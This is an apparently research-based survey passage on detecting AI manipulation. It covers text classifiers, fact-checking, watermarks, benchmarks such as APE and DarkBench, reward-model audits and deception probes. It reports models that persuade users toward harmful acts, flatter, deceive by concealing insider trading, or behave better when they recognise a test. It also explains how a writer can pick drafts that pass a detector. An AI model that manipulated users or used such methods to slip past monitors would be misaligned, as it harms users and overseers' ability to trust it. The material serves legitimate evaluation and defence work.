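Texting everyone and randomising only the people who reply would be far easier. Half would talk with the chatbot about the election and half about something unrelated. Both groups would then consist of people willing to talk to a chatbot, and the expected difference between them would be ten points, which takes about 400 people per group to detect. At a reply rate of 1.7%, that means texting about 47,000 voters, or more if many don't answer a later survey about how they voted.

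Such a trial would measure separately how many people reply and how much their opinions change. If few people replied but their opinions changed as much as those of laboratory participants, Simon would be right that attention is the main obstacle, and anyone who already had people's attention could have a large influence. If the people who replied barely changed their opinions, the laboratory results would be misleading. The petition results suggest that researchers should measure actions as well as opinions, and the decay in the debate experiments suggests that they should check again months later.

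The companies that run assistants are in the best position to measure the effects. A company often releases a new model to some users before others. If it chose the first users at random, it could compare what the two groups did next, such as how many returned what they had bought. To find out whether the model had gained approval by being less truthful, the company would also have to fact-check a sample of the answers. Outside researchers can't do this without the company's records.

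The answer may also change as models improve. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch judged that AI's influence was still well within the human range, but reasonably likely to exceed that of the best human persuaders in the near future. Researchers would need to repeat any field trial with newer models, because results from one year's models would be weak evidence about the next year's.

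## Detecting manipulation from the text alone

Someone who receives a suspicious message usually has only its text. They can't see how the developer trained the model, how many drafts the model wrote or what it would have told another reader. Software can search the text for warning signs, but different tools look for different things, and people often treat a result from one as if it came from another.

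### Four targets

A detector might look for false claims, manipulative rhetoric, machine authorship, or signs that someone selected the text because it wins approval. Manipulative rhetoric here means wording that exploits a reader's emotions or distorts an argument, such as name-calling or a false choice between two options. The table applies all four checks to messages about the phone without 5G.

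| Message | False claim | Manipulative rhetoric | Machine-written | Selected for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot trained on clicks writes, "It works on every major carrier's 5G network." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A salesperson improvises, "Only a fool would walk past this price." | No | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot with no such training writes, "The listing doesn't mention 5G, so check with the maker." | No | No | Yes | No |
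| An advertiser writes 20 slogans and runs the one with the most clicks, "Five stars for its screen!", which is true. | No | No | No | Yes |

A claim checker would catch only the chatbot's lie about 5G, and a rhetoric classifier would catch only the salesperson. An authorship detector would flag both chatbots, even though one is honest. None of the three detectors would flag the slogan, although it may mislead shoppers who assume a phone with five stars has 5G.

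Selection is the hardest to detect because most of the evidence for it is in drafts that nobody published. A slogan picked from many drafts could also have been the first one the advertiser thought of. A large sample from one source can reveal more. Suppose a model ended 10% of its ads with a question before it was trained on clicks, and 40% afterwards. One ad that ends with a question is weak evidence of such training, but 40 in a sample of 100 is strong evidence if the reader knows the original rate.

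### How people label rhetoric

Much of the research on rhetoric classifiers grew out of work on propaganda in the news. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) introduced 451 articles in which people had marked phrases that used any of 18 techniques, including loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. SemEval, a series of contests in which research teams test software on shared data, based a 2020 task on this work and condensed the list to 14 techniques. Later SemEval tasks covered memes and news in several languages, and by 2023 the list for news had grown to 23 techniques.

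*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling with a newer list of 25 persuasion techniques. Two trained native speakers label each document and discuss difficult cases, then a curator checks their labels against the guidelines and corrects them. The teams found 7,412 uses of the techniques in 222 documents, a mix of parliamentary debates and posts on the messaging app Telegram.

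Depending on the language, 46% to 59% of the sentences contained at least one technique. The techniques include appeals to values and to authority, which honest speakers also use. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore find rhetoric, but someone still has to decide whether it is manipulative. The taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong.

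In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied manipulation in private conversation. They collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had three students judge whether each one contained manipulation. The students also identified the techniques used, from a list of 11, and the vulnerabilities the manipulator might be exploiting, from a list of five. Film dialogue is more dramatic than ordinary talk, so for *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label 5,000 unscripted conversations from web videos.

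To build a classifier, researchers adjust a language model until its labels match the human ones, then test it on examples it hasn't seen. They can also skip the training, give a general-purpose model the definitions and ask it for a label. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) and recall (the share of deserving items that get flagged):

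F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with 60% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.72. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so a classifier can't score high just by always choosing the most common category.

### Disagreement between labellers

If careful people disagree about which messages are manipulative, no classifier can agree with all of them. Labellers agree well about whole articles. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), for example, three people disagreed little about which of 200 articles were propaganda. Labellers agree less about conversations, and less still when they have to mark the exact phrase and name the technique.

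How well annotators agree on labels for tweets depends heavily on the categories. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova et al., 2026) compares two sets of labels. One set names the technique in a tweet, and the other names its purpose, such as shifting blame. The measures in the table differ slightly, but for all of them 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance agreement.

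| What people had to judge | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an article is propaganda | *When Agents Persuade* | 0.83 |
| Whether a film dialogue contains manipulation | Wang and colleagues | 0.60 |
| The main technique in a propaganda tweet | Stähelin and colleagues | 0.59 |
| Whether an unscripted conversation contains manipulation | Gao and colleagues | 0.52 |
| The main purpose of a propaganda tweet | Stähelin and colleagues | 0.31 |
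| Which phrases in an article use which technique | *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* | 0.31 |

The last figure comes from a trial with four people and six articles, before the researchers added a second stage in which labellers settled their differences. Some of the disagreement is also trivial, because two people may mark the same phrase but start or end it at different words.

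Higher figures in other studies often measure something easier. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) reports an average of 0.77 for memes, but this compares each labeller with the final labels, which the labellers had helped to decide. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of covert AI comments from a discontinued field experiment, reports 0.84 for labels of cognitive biases. The researchers had revised their definitions using the same examples, and they call their AI labeller's accuracy on those examples an upper bound.

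Experts and other people may also disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an AI judge that looks for eight manipulative cues. It matched the researchers' labels 95% of the time, but on a separate challenge set it matched other people's labels only 57% of the time. The researchers think the judge has learned a more stable and conservative idea of manipulation. It may equally have learned the experts' idea, which the public doesn't share. That matters if a company wants its users to accept its warnings about manipulation.

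### How well rhetoric classifiers work

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on sentences from English news and counted a sentence as propaganda if it contained any of 23 techniques. A coin toss would get a macro-F1 of 0.47. GPT-5 scored 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.67 without training for the task, and a much smaller model trained for it scored 0.74. When the trained model also had to find the propaganda phrase and name its technique, it scored only 0.24 on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap.

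Classifiers do best on techniques with a recognisable vocabulary. In the Slavic debates, trained models reached an F1 of 0.68 for name-calling in Bulgarian and 0.59 for loaded language in Polish. They scored 0.08 in Bulgarian and zero in Polish for deliberate vagueness. Piskorski and colleagues explain that people also find vagueness hard to spot, because they have to notice that something is missing. Distortion of an opponent's position is hard to detect because the reader has to remember what the opponent said.

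Tests on conversations can make models seem better at detecting manipulation than they are. Gao and colleagues tested models only on conversations where all three labellers had agreed, which excluded a third of those they had collected. About 70% of the test conversations were manipulative, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would be right about 70% of the time. GPT-5 Chat was right 71% of the time. It found nearly all of the manipulative conversations, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 85% of the harmless ones. The best model the researchers trained was right 81% of the time and flagged 23% of the harmless conversations. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but labellers will still disagree about which conversations are manipulative.

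Manipulation is also harder to detect in text on new topics or from new sources. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained a simple yes-or-no classifier on a larger collection of English articles, its score on new articles from that collection rose from 0.58 to 0.71, but its score on an older test set fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Training on both English and Arabic, with technique and phrase labels, raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.69, respectively.

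*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) tried giving a classifier information about each article's topic and persuasion techniques. This improved results on unfamiliar sources but worsened them when the training articles lacked political diversity. All the articles were about the war between Russia and Ukraine, so the findings may not hold for other subjects.

A common error is to treat a text as manipulative because its subject is emotionally charged. Stähelin and colleagues found that untrained models often flagged ordinary tweets about the war if they contained words such as "Nazi" or "genocide", even when the tweet was reporting an event or criticising the rhetoric. Training on just 210 labelled tweets greatly reduced these errors.

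These classifiers may also target the wrong techniques in chatbot text. Giving facts and evidence worked best in the political experiments, but a long message of calmly stated facts contains few of the techniques on any of these lists.

### Checking the claims

Fact-checking addresses that kind of message more directly, but people can't do enough of it. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an estimate that organisations around the world publish only about 110,000 fact-checks a year. Costello and colleagues used software to score 95,707 claims from their first three studies of conspiracy theories, though it did so far less thoroughly than a journalist would.

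Automated checkers broadly follow the steps that fact-checkers take, which *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes as deciding what is worth checking, gathering evidence and reaching a verdict. For the conspiracy conversations, the process worked like this:

1. A language model split each message into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions, advice and rhetoric.
2. The same model discarded claims that were too vague to check, and sorted the others by whether they supported or opposed the theory.
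3. A different model searched the live web for evidence and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true).
4. The researchers averaged the scores for each conversation and calculated the share of claims below 40.

Only about a third of the 35 claims in an average conversation were specific enough to check and supported the AI's side.

Averaging the scores of a message's claims can hide an error in the claim that matters. Suppose the shopper asks only whether the phone has 5G, and the store's assistant replies that it has a large screen, two cameras, a long-lasting battery and 5G. If the first three claims score 100 and the last scores 0, the message averages 75 and looks mostly accurate, even though it gets the shopper's question wrong. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They labelled 1,913 claims from chatbots'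 answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and tested six models as fact-checkers. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

The error rates in the conspiracy studies and the *Science* experiments on political persuasion are not directly comparable because the two projects used different thresholds. A claim scoring 45 would count as inaccurate in the *Science* experiments, where the threshold was 50, but wouldn't count as false in the conspiracy studies.

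Finding the right evidence is often harder than judging it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on four collections of claims. The best system on life-science claims had a macro-F1 of 0.70, but only 0.31 on social media posts about climate. The climate posts used informal language, and the system had to find the relevant papers among 394,000 abstracts instead of about 5,000. When the researchers gave the models the correct evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

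On the climate posts, models that read only the claim did better than the most advanced systems that used evidence, partly because poor search results had misled those systems. The wording of the posts also seems to have been a clue to whether they were true, so a model could score well by learning what false claims about climate usually sound like. Such a model would be easy to fool with a false claim written in the style of a true one, which is what training on approval might produce.

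Hackenburg and colleagues compared their checker with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, and the accuracy scores correlated at 0.84. They chose the messages to cover the range from inaccurate to accurate. This is a sensible way to test a checker, but it usually produces a higher correlation than a random sample would, because most messages in a random sample have similar scores. All the messages also came from one model, GPT-4o.

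*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* found that checkers do worse in underrepresented languages. *CANDY* (2025) tested 19 models on Chinese misinformation and found that they struggled with recent events. That is a serious weakness for monitoring elections or epidemics, when people most need quick answers.

Even a perfect claim checker would miss palters, because it tests whether each claim is true (what Costello and colleagues call local truth) and not whether the conclusion is true (global truth). It would also miss misleading framing, which can leave every fact unchanged. And it couldn't check claims that have no public source, such as the personal stories invented for the covert Reddit accounts. For those, a careful checker would report that it didn't have enough information, which wouldn't help the reader.

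### Comparing confidence with evidence

Another approach is to ask whether a text sounds surer than its evidence allows. Software can turn words of certainty into rough probabilities, for example by asking people what they take "probably" to mean, and subtract the support that a claim checker finds:

mismatch = stated confidence − support

If "definitely" means 95% and the evidence gives the phone a 10% chance of having 5G, then "It definitely has 5G" has a mismatch of 85 points. If "might" means 30%, then "It might have 5G" has a mismatch of 20 points. A negative mismatch means the writer was too cautious. An auditor should count negative mismatches separately, because otherwise needless hedging about the battery could cancel out a lie about 5G.

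The comparison could catch unsupported claims that nobody has proved false, and it wouldn't penalise writers for admitting uncertainty. But most sentences contain no words like "probably" or "certainly", so the software has to assume a confidence level for them. If it assumes 90%, the method becomes little more than claim checking.

The hedging experiments described earlier tested parts of this idea. They suggest that honest statements of certainty help readers, but that models often leave hedges out of wrong answers. The wording alone is therefore a poor guide, and readers have to rely mostly on the evidence. The experiments covered only answers to questions, so they don't show how well the comparison would identify manipulation in a persuasive conversation.

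A manipulator can also reduce the mismatch without becoming more honest. "Many buyers say it may work on 5G" is a weak claim that is hard to refute, but some shoppers will still take it as a yes.

### Authorship detectors and watermarks

Authorship detectors look for statistical traces of machine writing, such as long runs of words that a language model could easily have predicted. Watermarks are traces that a developer adds on purpose. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two new halves at each step, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 of them. A count of 130 or more would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

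A watermark is good evidence that a particular system wrote a text. A missing watermark is much weaker evidence that no model wrote it, because the writer may have used a model that doesn't add watermarks or had another model reword the output.

Neither tool measures honesty, because honest and dishonest people alike may write by hand or use a chatbot, for example to tidy up a paragraph. Knowing a text's origin can still help expose a fake account or a coordinated campaign, where the lie is about who is writing.

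Authorship can also skew tests of manipulation detectors. If all the manipulative examples come from a chatbot and all the harmless ones from people, a classifier can score well by recognising machine writing. It would then flag harmless chatbot text and miss manipulation written by people.

### When manipulation is rare

Suppose a company screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative. Its detector catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore raises 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

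Most of the detector's flags are wrong because so few of the messages are manipulative. With the same error rates and 5,000 manipulative messages, 95% of its flags would be right. Researchers often test detectors on collections where at least half of the examples are manipulative, so the precision they report can be far higher than a company would see. When only 1% of messages are manipulative, the company would need a detector that wrongly flags no more than 0.9% of harmless messages to get half of its flags right.

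The best model that Gao and colleagues trained caught 83% of the manipulative conversations in their test and wrongly flagged 23% of the rest. If one conversation in 100 were manipulative, only about 3.5% of its flags would be right. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while building their collection. GPT-4 flagged 1,378 film dialogues as manipulative, but the researchers agreed with only 464 of those flags (34%) after reading the dialogues.

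A detector with many false alarms can still help choose which messages people should review. Reviewing 585 messages is much less work than reviewing 10,000, and the reviewers would find 90 of the 100 manipulative ones. But the detector would be unsuitable for automatic punishment, because 495 innocent people would lose a post or an account. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that propaganda detectors could also suppress satire and legitimate criticism, and recommend using them to support trained reviewers.

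The same detector can also compare two sources. It would flag 5.85% of messages from a chatbot that manipulates in one message out of 100, and 5% from one that never does. With 10,000 messages from each, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though most of the flags are wrong. But the comparison works only if the detector has the same false alarm rate on both chatbots. The rates probably differ if one chatbot mostly discusses wars and the other mostly discusses phones.

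### Text that passes the detector

These error rates apply only if writers ignore the detector. A writer who can query it can test several drafts and send one that passes. If each manipulative draft has a 10% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, a writer with 22 drafts has a 90% chance that at least one will pass. Drafts of the same message resemble each other, so the writer may need more than 22, but a language model can produce hundreds very cheaply.

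A writer who can run the detector can also use it to filter drafts before choosing the most persuasive one. Someone who would otherwise have picked from 20 drafts can generate 200, discard the 180 or so that the detector flags, and pick from the rest. If the drafts that pass are as persuasive on average as the others, the detector forces the writer to generate more drafts but doesn't make the chosen message less persuasive. A developer could also reward a model during training for text that passes, which would teach the model to avoid whatever the detector recognises.

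The detector recognises features that often accompany manipulation, and a writer can remove those features while still aiming to manipulate the reader. Selecting drafts that pass the detector can therefore yield manipulative text. If the detector recognised manipulation itself, the drafts that passed would be harmless.

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four language models rewrite persuasive news passages, diplomats' posts and Reddit arguments, then had the same models try to detect the persuasion. Compared with the human originals, detection F1 fell by an average of 20% when the writing models aimed for subtlety, but rose by 5% when they aimed for a stronger effect and by 10% when they wrote freely from a one-sentence summary. AI persuasion may therefore be easier to detect than human persuasion unless someone tries to hide it.

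The writing models made only one attempt and got no feedback from the detectors, so a writer who could query a detector would probably evade it more often. But the researchers didn't measure whether the subtle versions changed anyone's mind. Labellers who checked a sample of the rewritten texts nearly always judged them persuasive, but removing the obvious rhetoric may have made them less persuasive than the originals. If so, a detector would do some good by pushing manipulators towards weaker messages.

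Keeping the detector secret, or limiting how often anyone can query it, would make this kind of selection harder but wouldn't prevent it, because a writer can practise on a similar detector. The subtle rewrites lowered the scores of all four models in all six languages the researchers tried.

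## Detecting manipulation by testing the model

Someone who can question the model can detect manipulation much more easily than someone who has only a message it wrote. They can ask the same question many times, then change one detail and see whether the answer changes. Any customer can do this with a chatbot. The company that built it can also compare it with earlier versions, examine the reward model used to train it, and look at its internal activity while it writes.

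### Changing one detail at a time

Suppose an auditor suspects that a store's assistant slants its answers to make sales. The auditor writes 200 questions about phones and asks each one twice. The product listing is the same both times, but one time the assistant's instructions mention that the store earns a commission on the phone. An honest assistant should make the same factual claims both times.

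Language models choose their words partly at random, so a few answers will change even if the commission has no effect. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose 40 of the 200 answers change, and 34 of those favour the phone more when there is a commission. If the changes were random, about 20 would go each way, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in 100,000 tries.

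The auditor can run the same test on the user's opinion by having the shopper say in one version that they're sure the phone has 5G. The auditor should compare only the factual claims, since an assistant can reasonably be gentler when correcting someone who will be disappointed.

An assistant that always says yes would pass both tests, because its answer never changes. So the auditor also has to change the facts while keeping everything else the same, as Liang and colleagues did when they varied what their shopping assistant knew.

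Tests with randomly chosen users can easily miss manipulation that targets only a few people. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained manipulated only the 2% of users who rewarded it. An auditor who tried 100 random users would have a 13% chance of meeting none of them, and would need to try 149 to get that chance below 5%. Sending the same request from users with deliberately different backgrounds, including some who seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, is more efficient.

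### The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation

Researchers can test whether a chatbot would try to talk someone into joining a terrorist group, though they can't ethically test whether it could persuade real people. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) to test for such attempts. Several of them work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

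APE has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless facts and opinions. The others are controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers seriously harmful, such as mass murder. A model is instructed to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts at 20 or lower on a 0–100 scale. GPT-4o also judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and another model identifies refusals.

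The 2025 results showed a gap in safety training. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the harmful acts, but it tried to persuade the user to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. After the researchers fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards, it attempted persuasion at least 93% of the time for every type of harmful act.

FAR.AI told the developers what it had found. Its report *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes large reductions in attempts to persuade people on harmful topics by an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro and by the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never made such attempts, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A good result for one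 model evidently does not reliably carry over to its successor.

Gemini 3 Pro's result also depended on how much it reasoned before answering. It attempted persuasion about 90% of the time on the low reasoning setting and about 25% on the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both. Kowal and colleagues say that changing the prompt doesn't affect the overall results, which seems right for the change they describe. But the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning settings is bigger than many gaps between models, so a single score for it would be misleading.

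The AI judge is reasonably good at yes-or-no judgements. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages, in a sample that included many difficult cases and no outright refusals. It is bad at judging how forceful a message is. When Kowal and colleagues had GPT-4o write with varying force and asked the judge to estimate the level, it was right 86% of the time on the coarsest scale and 2% of the time on a 100-point scale. The test therefore counts a half-hearted paragraph the same as a dangerous one. The conversations also tend to drift off topic after a few rounds, so the researchers normally stop at three.

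An attempt to persuade in APE may not convince anyone. But Costello and colleagues used the same judge on conversations with real people, and found that standard GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Those attempts changed people's beliefs.

APE has a larger limitation as a way to detect models that write for trust. Its prompts instruct the model to persuade, so it measures whether a model will obey a bad instruction. A model that had learned from approval data to mislead shoppers might still refuse every harmful request in APE and get an excellent score.

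### DarkBench

DarkBench, which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, tests chatbots for manipulation that nobody requested. In web design, a "dark pattern" is a design that tricks people into doing something, such as keeping a subscription that is hard to cancel. DarkBench applies this idea to chatbots. Its 660 prompts give a model the chance to flatter the user, encourage emotional attachment, favour its developer's products, or change the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase, among other things. AI judges found such patterns in 48% of the answers from 14 models.

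DarkBench's prompts are meant to elicit bad behaviour, so its 48% figure doesn't estimate how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use. It also tests only single answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues that no benchmark of this kind can show whether a person would have changed their mind.

### Google DeepMind's trials with people

That objection comes from Google DeepMind researchers who ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. Then about a third of them read cards with arguments for one side. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In half of these chats, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues, such as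 appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. In the other half, they instructed it not to deceive anyone.

An AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of Gemini's messages about public policy when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal. The table shows how many people who initially leaned the other way changed sides. The percentages come from the counts in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

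| Subject | Read cards | Chatted, hidden goal only | Chatted, hidden goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to in conversations about public policy, but the share of people who changed sides rose by three points, which could easily be chance. The instructions made a clear difference to that share only in conversations about food supplements. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to change more. The number of manipulative cues a model uses and its influence on people are therefore poor estimates of each other.

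The experiments had no group that chatted with an honest Gemini, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from conversation itself. The researchers suggest that chatting may simply have been a better way to learn about investment funds than reading cards. The cards also varied, and those about supplements, which took the form of focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. This may be why Gemini did so badly against them.

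Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Simulated participants are an even less reliable substitute. When another language model played the participant, the share of Gemini's messages with manipulative cues rose to 64.5% with the instructions to use them and 22.3% without. (It was 1.9% when Gemini's only task was to help the participant decide.)

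Google DeepMind (2026) uses these experiments to check new models against a risk threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than its predecessor, but that the company saw no evidence that it did so more effectively. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of people changing sides had roughly doubled, and that the test was too small to rule out chance. Their criticism is fair, because a small test that finds no clear increase is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

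Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses harmful manipulation. Its chapter on the effectiveness of safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better during the test than afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, but the ability makes good test results harder to trust.

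APE makes it easy for a model to recognize that it is being tested, because the standard prompt mentions a research study on persuasion. When Kowal and colleagues removed that sentence and another urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on the harmful topics fell to 75%. We would expect the rate to rise if the model behaved well only when watched. Gemini may have taken the mention of research as permission, or removing the other sentence may have caused the drop.

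An auditor can check whether a model manipulates less when tested by giving it two versions of each request, one that looks like a test and one copied from ordinary use. If the model manipulates more in the realistic version, its test scores understate how much it manipulates. But this works only if the model doesn't recognize the realistic version as a test, and newer models may be better at recognizing it.

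### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who has kept an earlier version of a model can find out whether training made its answers more accurate or only more convincing. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 700 right. Human evaluators, who don't know which version wrote which answer, accept 90% of the right answers from both. They accept 40% of the wrong answers from the old version and 60% from the new one.

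| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Right answers accepted | 630 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptance) | 120 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Approval | 75% | 81% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 84% | 78% |

The whole six-point gain in approval comes from wrong answers, so an answer that evaluators accept is now less likely to be right. A developer who looked only at approval would mistake this for an improvement. If the model had learned more about the subject, its accuracy should have risen, and if it had only learned to write more clearly, its errors should have become easier to spot. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded the model for being trusted.

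The false acceptance rate could also rise even if the new version had learned nothing about hiding errors. It might have corrected 60 obvious errors and made 60 subtle ones on harder questions. To rule this out, the developer should compare only the questions that both versions got wrong. The developer should also check how often evaluators accepted right answers. If that rate rose too, the new version would be more convincing in general, not just when it was wrong.

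Measuring accuracy requires only an answer key, but measuring the false acceptance rate requires human evaluators, because a language model acting as judge may not miss the same errors people do. Answers should be assigned to evaluators at random, and no evaluator should see both versions' answers to the same question. Evaluators should have about as much time as the model's real users, and the same tools. A bonus for correct judgments gives them a reason to check the answers. Wen and colleagues' experiments with readers and programmers followed much of this design.

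To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need about 97 judgments of wrong answers for each version. If 70% of answers are correct, getting that many would take about 320 judgments per version. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 5,100 judgments per version. They would need still more if each evaluator judged many answers, since a few credulous people could then distort the result.

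### Auditing the reward model

An auditor with access to the reward model can look for trouble before anyone trains on it. The auditor takes an answer, rewrites it to change the style but not the content, and compares the two scores:

change in score = r(x, rewritten answer) − r(x, original answer)

In a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(change in score) is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the rewritten answer to the original. Suppose that praising the shopper's taste adds 0.6 to the score, while correcting a false claim about battery life adds 0.3. The reward model then predicts that raters would prefer the flattering version to the original 65% of the time, and the corrected version 57%. Training on these scores would reward an assistant more for flattering shoppers than for correcting the claim about battery life.

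*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of bias in models trained to predict human preferences. It tested them on pairs of answers in which one had exaggerated length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models chose the exaggerated answer more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 40% of cases. In existing data, these features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) but a positive one with a strong reward model's preferences (0.36). Reward models can therefore favor a style more strongly than people do, including styles that people don't favor at all.

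*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. Shapira and colleagues did the same kind of audit when they compared agreeing and correcting replies.

A language model asked to add praise to an answer may also fix the grammar or drop a fact. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial solution called RATE, which rewrites the answer twice, first to add the praise and then to remove it. It compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both have been through the rewriting model, so its unintended changes should mostly cancel out. The auditor still has to check that the rewrites kept the facts.

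An audit also covers only the styles that someone thought to test. For example, the named scales that Wojtowicz and colleagues produced for chatbot answers missed most of the variation among those answers. Not all of that variation affects the reward, but some may. Feature discovery in preference data can suggest other styles to test.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes one of these lists, h, and estimates the probability that some property is present:

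P(property) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples, such as statements they know to be true or false, and leave the language model unchanged. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute h anyway.

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to estimate whether the listener in a conversation had been persuaded, what personality the listener had, and which strategy the persuader was using. The probes could locate the point in a conversation where persuasion succeeded. They did about as well as asking a language model to analyse the text, and sometimes better at identifying the strategy, while using much less computation.

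These probes detect persuasion, which may be honest. They would be useful for finding the persuasive parts of a million conversations, but someone would still have to check whether the persuader was telling the truth.

Other probes are designed to detect deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) tested one on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. If one response in 100 were deceptive, about half of the probe's flags would be right, a far higher share than for the text classifiers for manipulation. The researchers still concluded that such probes weren't a robust defence. The insider trading scenario also covers only one way of misleading someone, in which the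 model has access to the truth and hides it.

Suppose the store's assistant says that a phone has 5G, and a truth probe uses the assistant's activations to estimate the probability that the claim is true. If the listing rules out 5G and the probe gives 5%, the assistant represents the claim as false but makes it anyway. If the listing doesn't mention 5G and the probe gives 50%, the assistant probably doesn't represent the claim as either true or false, and says yes because shoppers like that answer. A probe that looks for claims the model represents as false would catch only the first case, but approval training can easily produce the second.

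A reading of 50% is ambiguous because a probe that doesn't work can also give it. The auditor can check the probe on phones whose listings show whether the claim is true. This ambiguity makes it hard to interpret Wen and colleagues' failed probe for flawed programs. A model may also come to believe its own inventions, as Wei and colleagues' prosecutors seem to have done. An accurate probe would then show that the model represents the false claim as true.

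Researchers can also investigate what a model knows without looking inside it. The truth constraint eliminated most of GPT-4o's false claims in favour of conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that the model could tell which claims were true well enough to follow the instruction. The average number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 before and 12.0 after), so the model didn't reduce its false claims just by saying less. Most of the earlier falsehoods were therefore probably avoidable. The remaining falsehoods could be errors the model didn't recognise, or ones it made despite the instruction.

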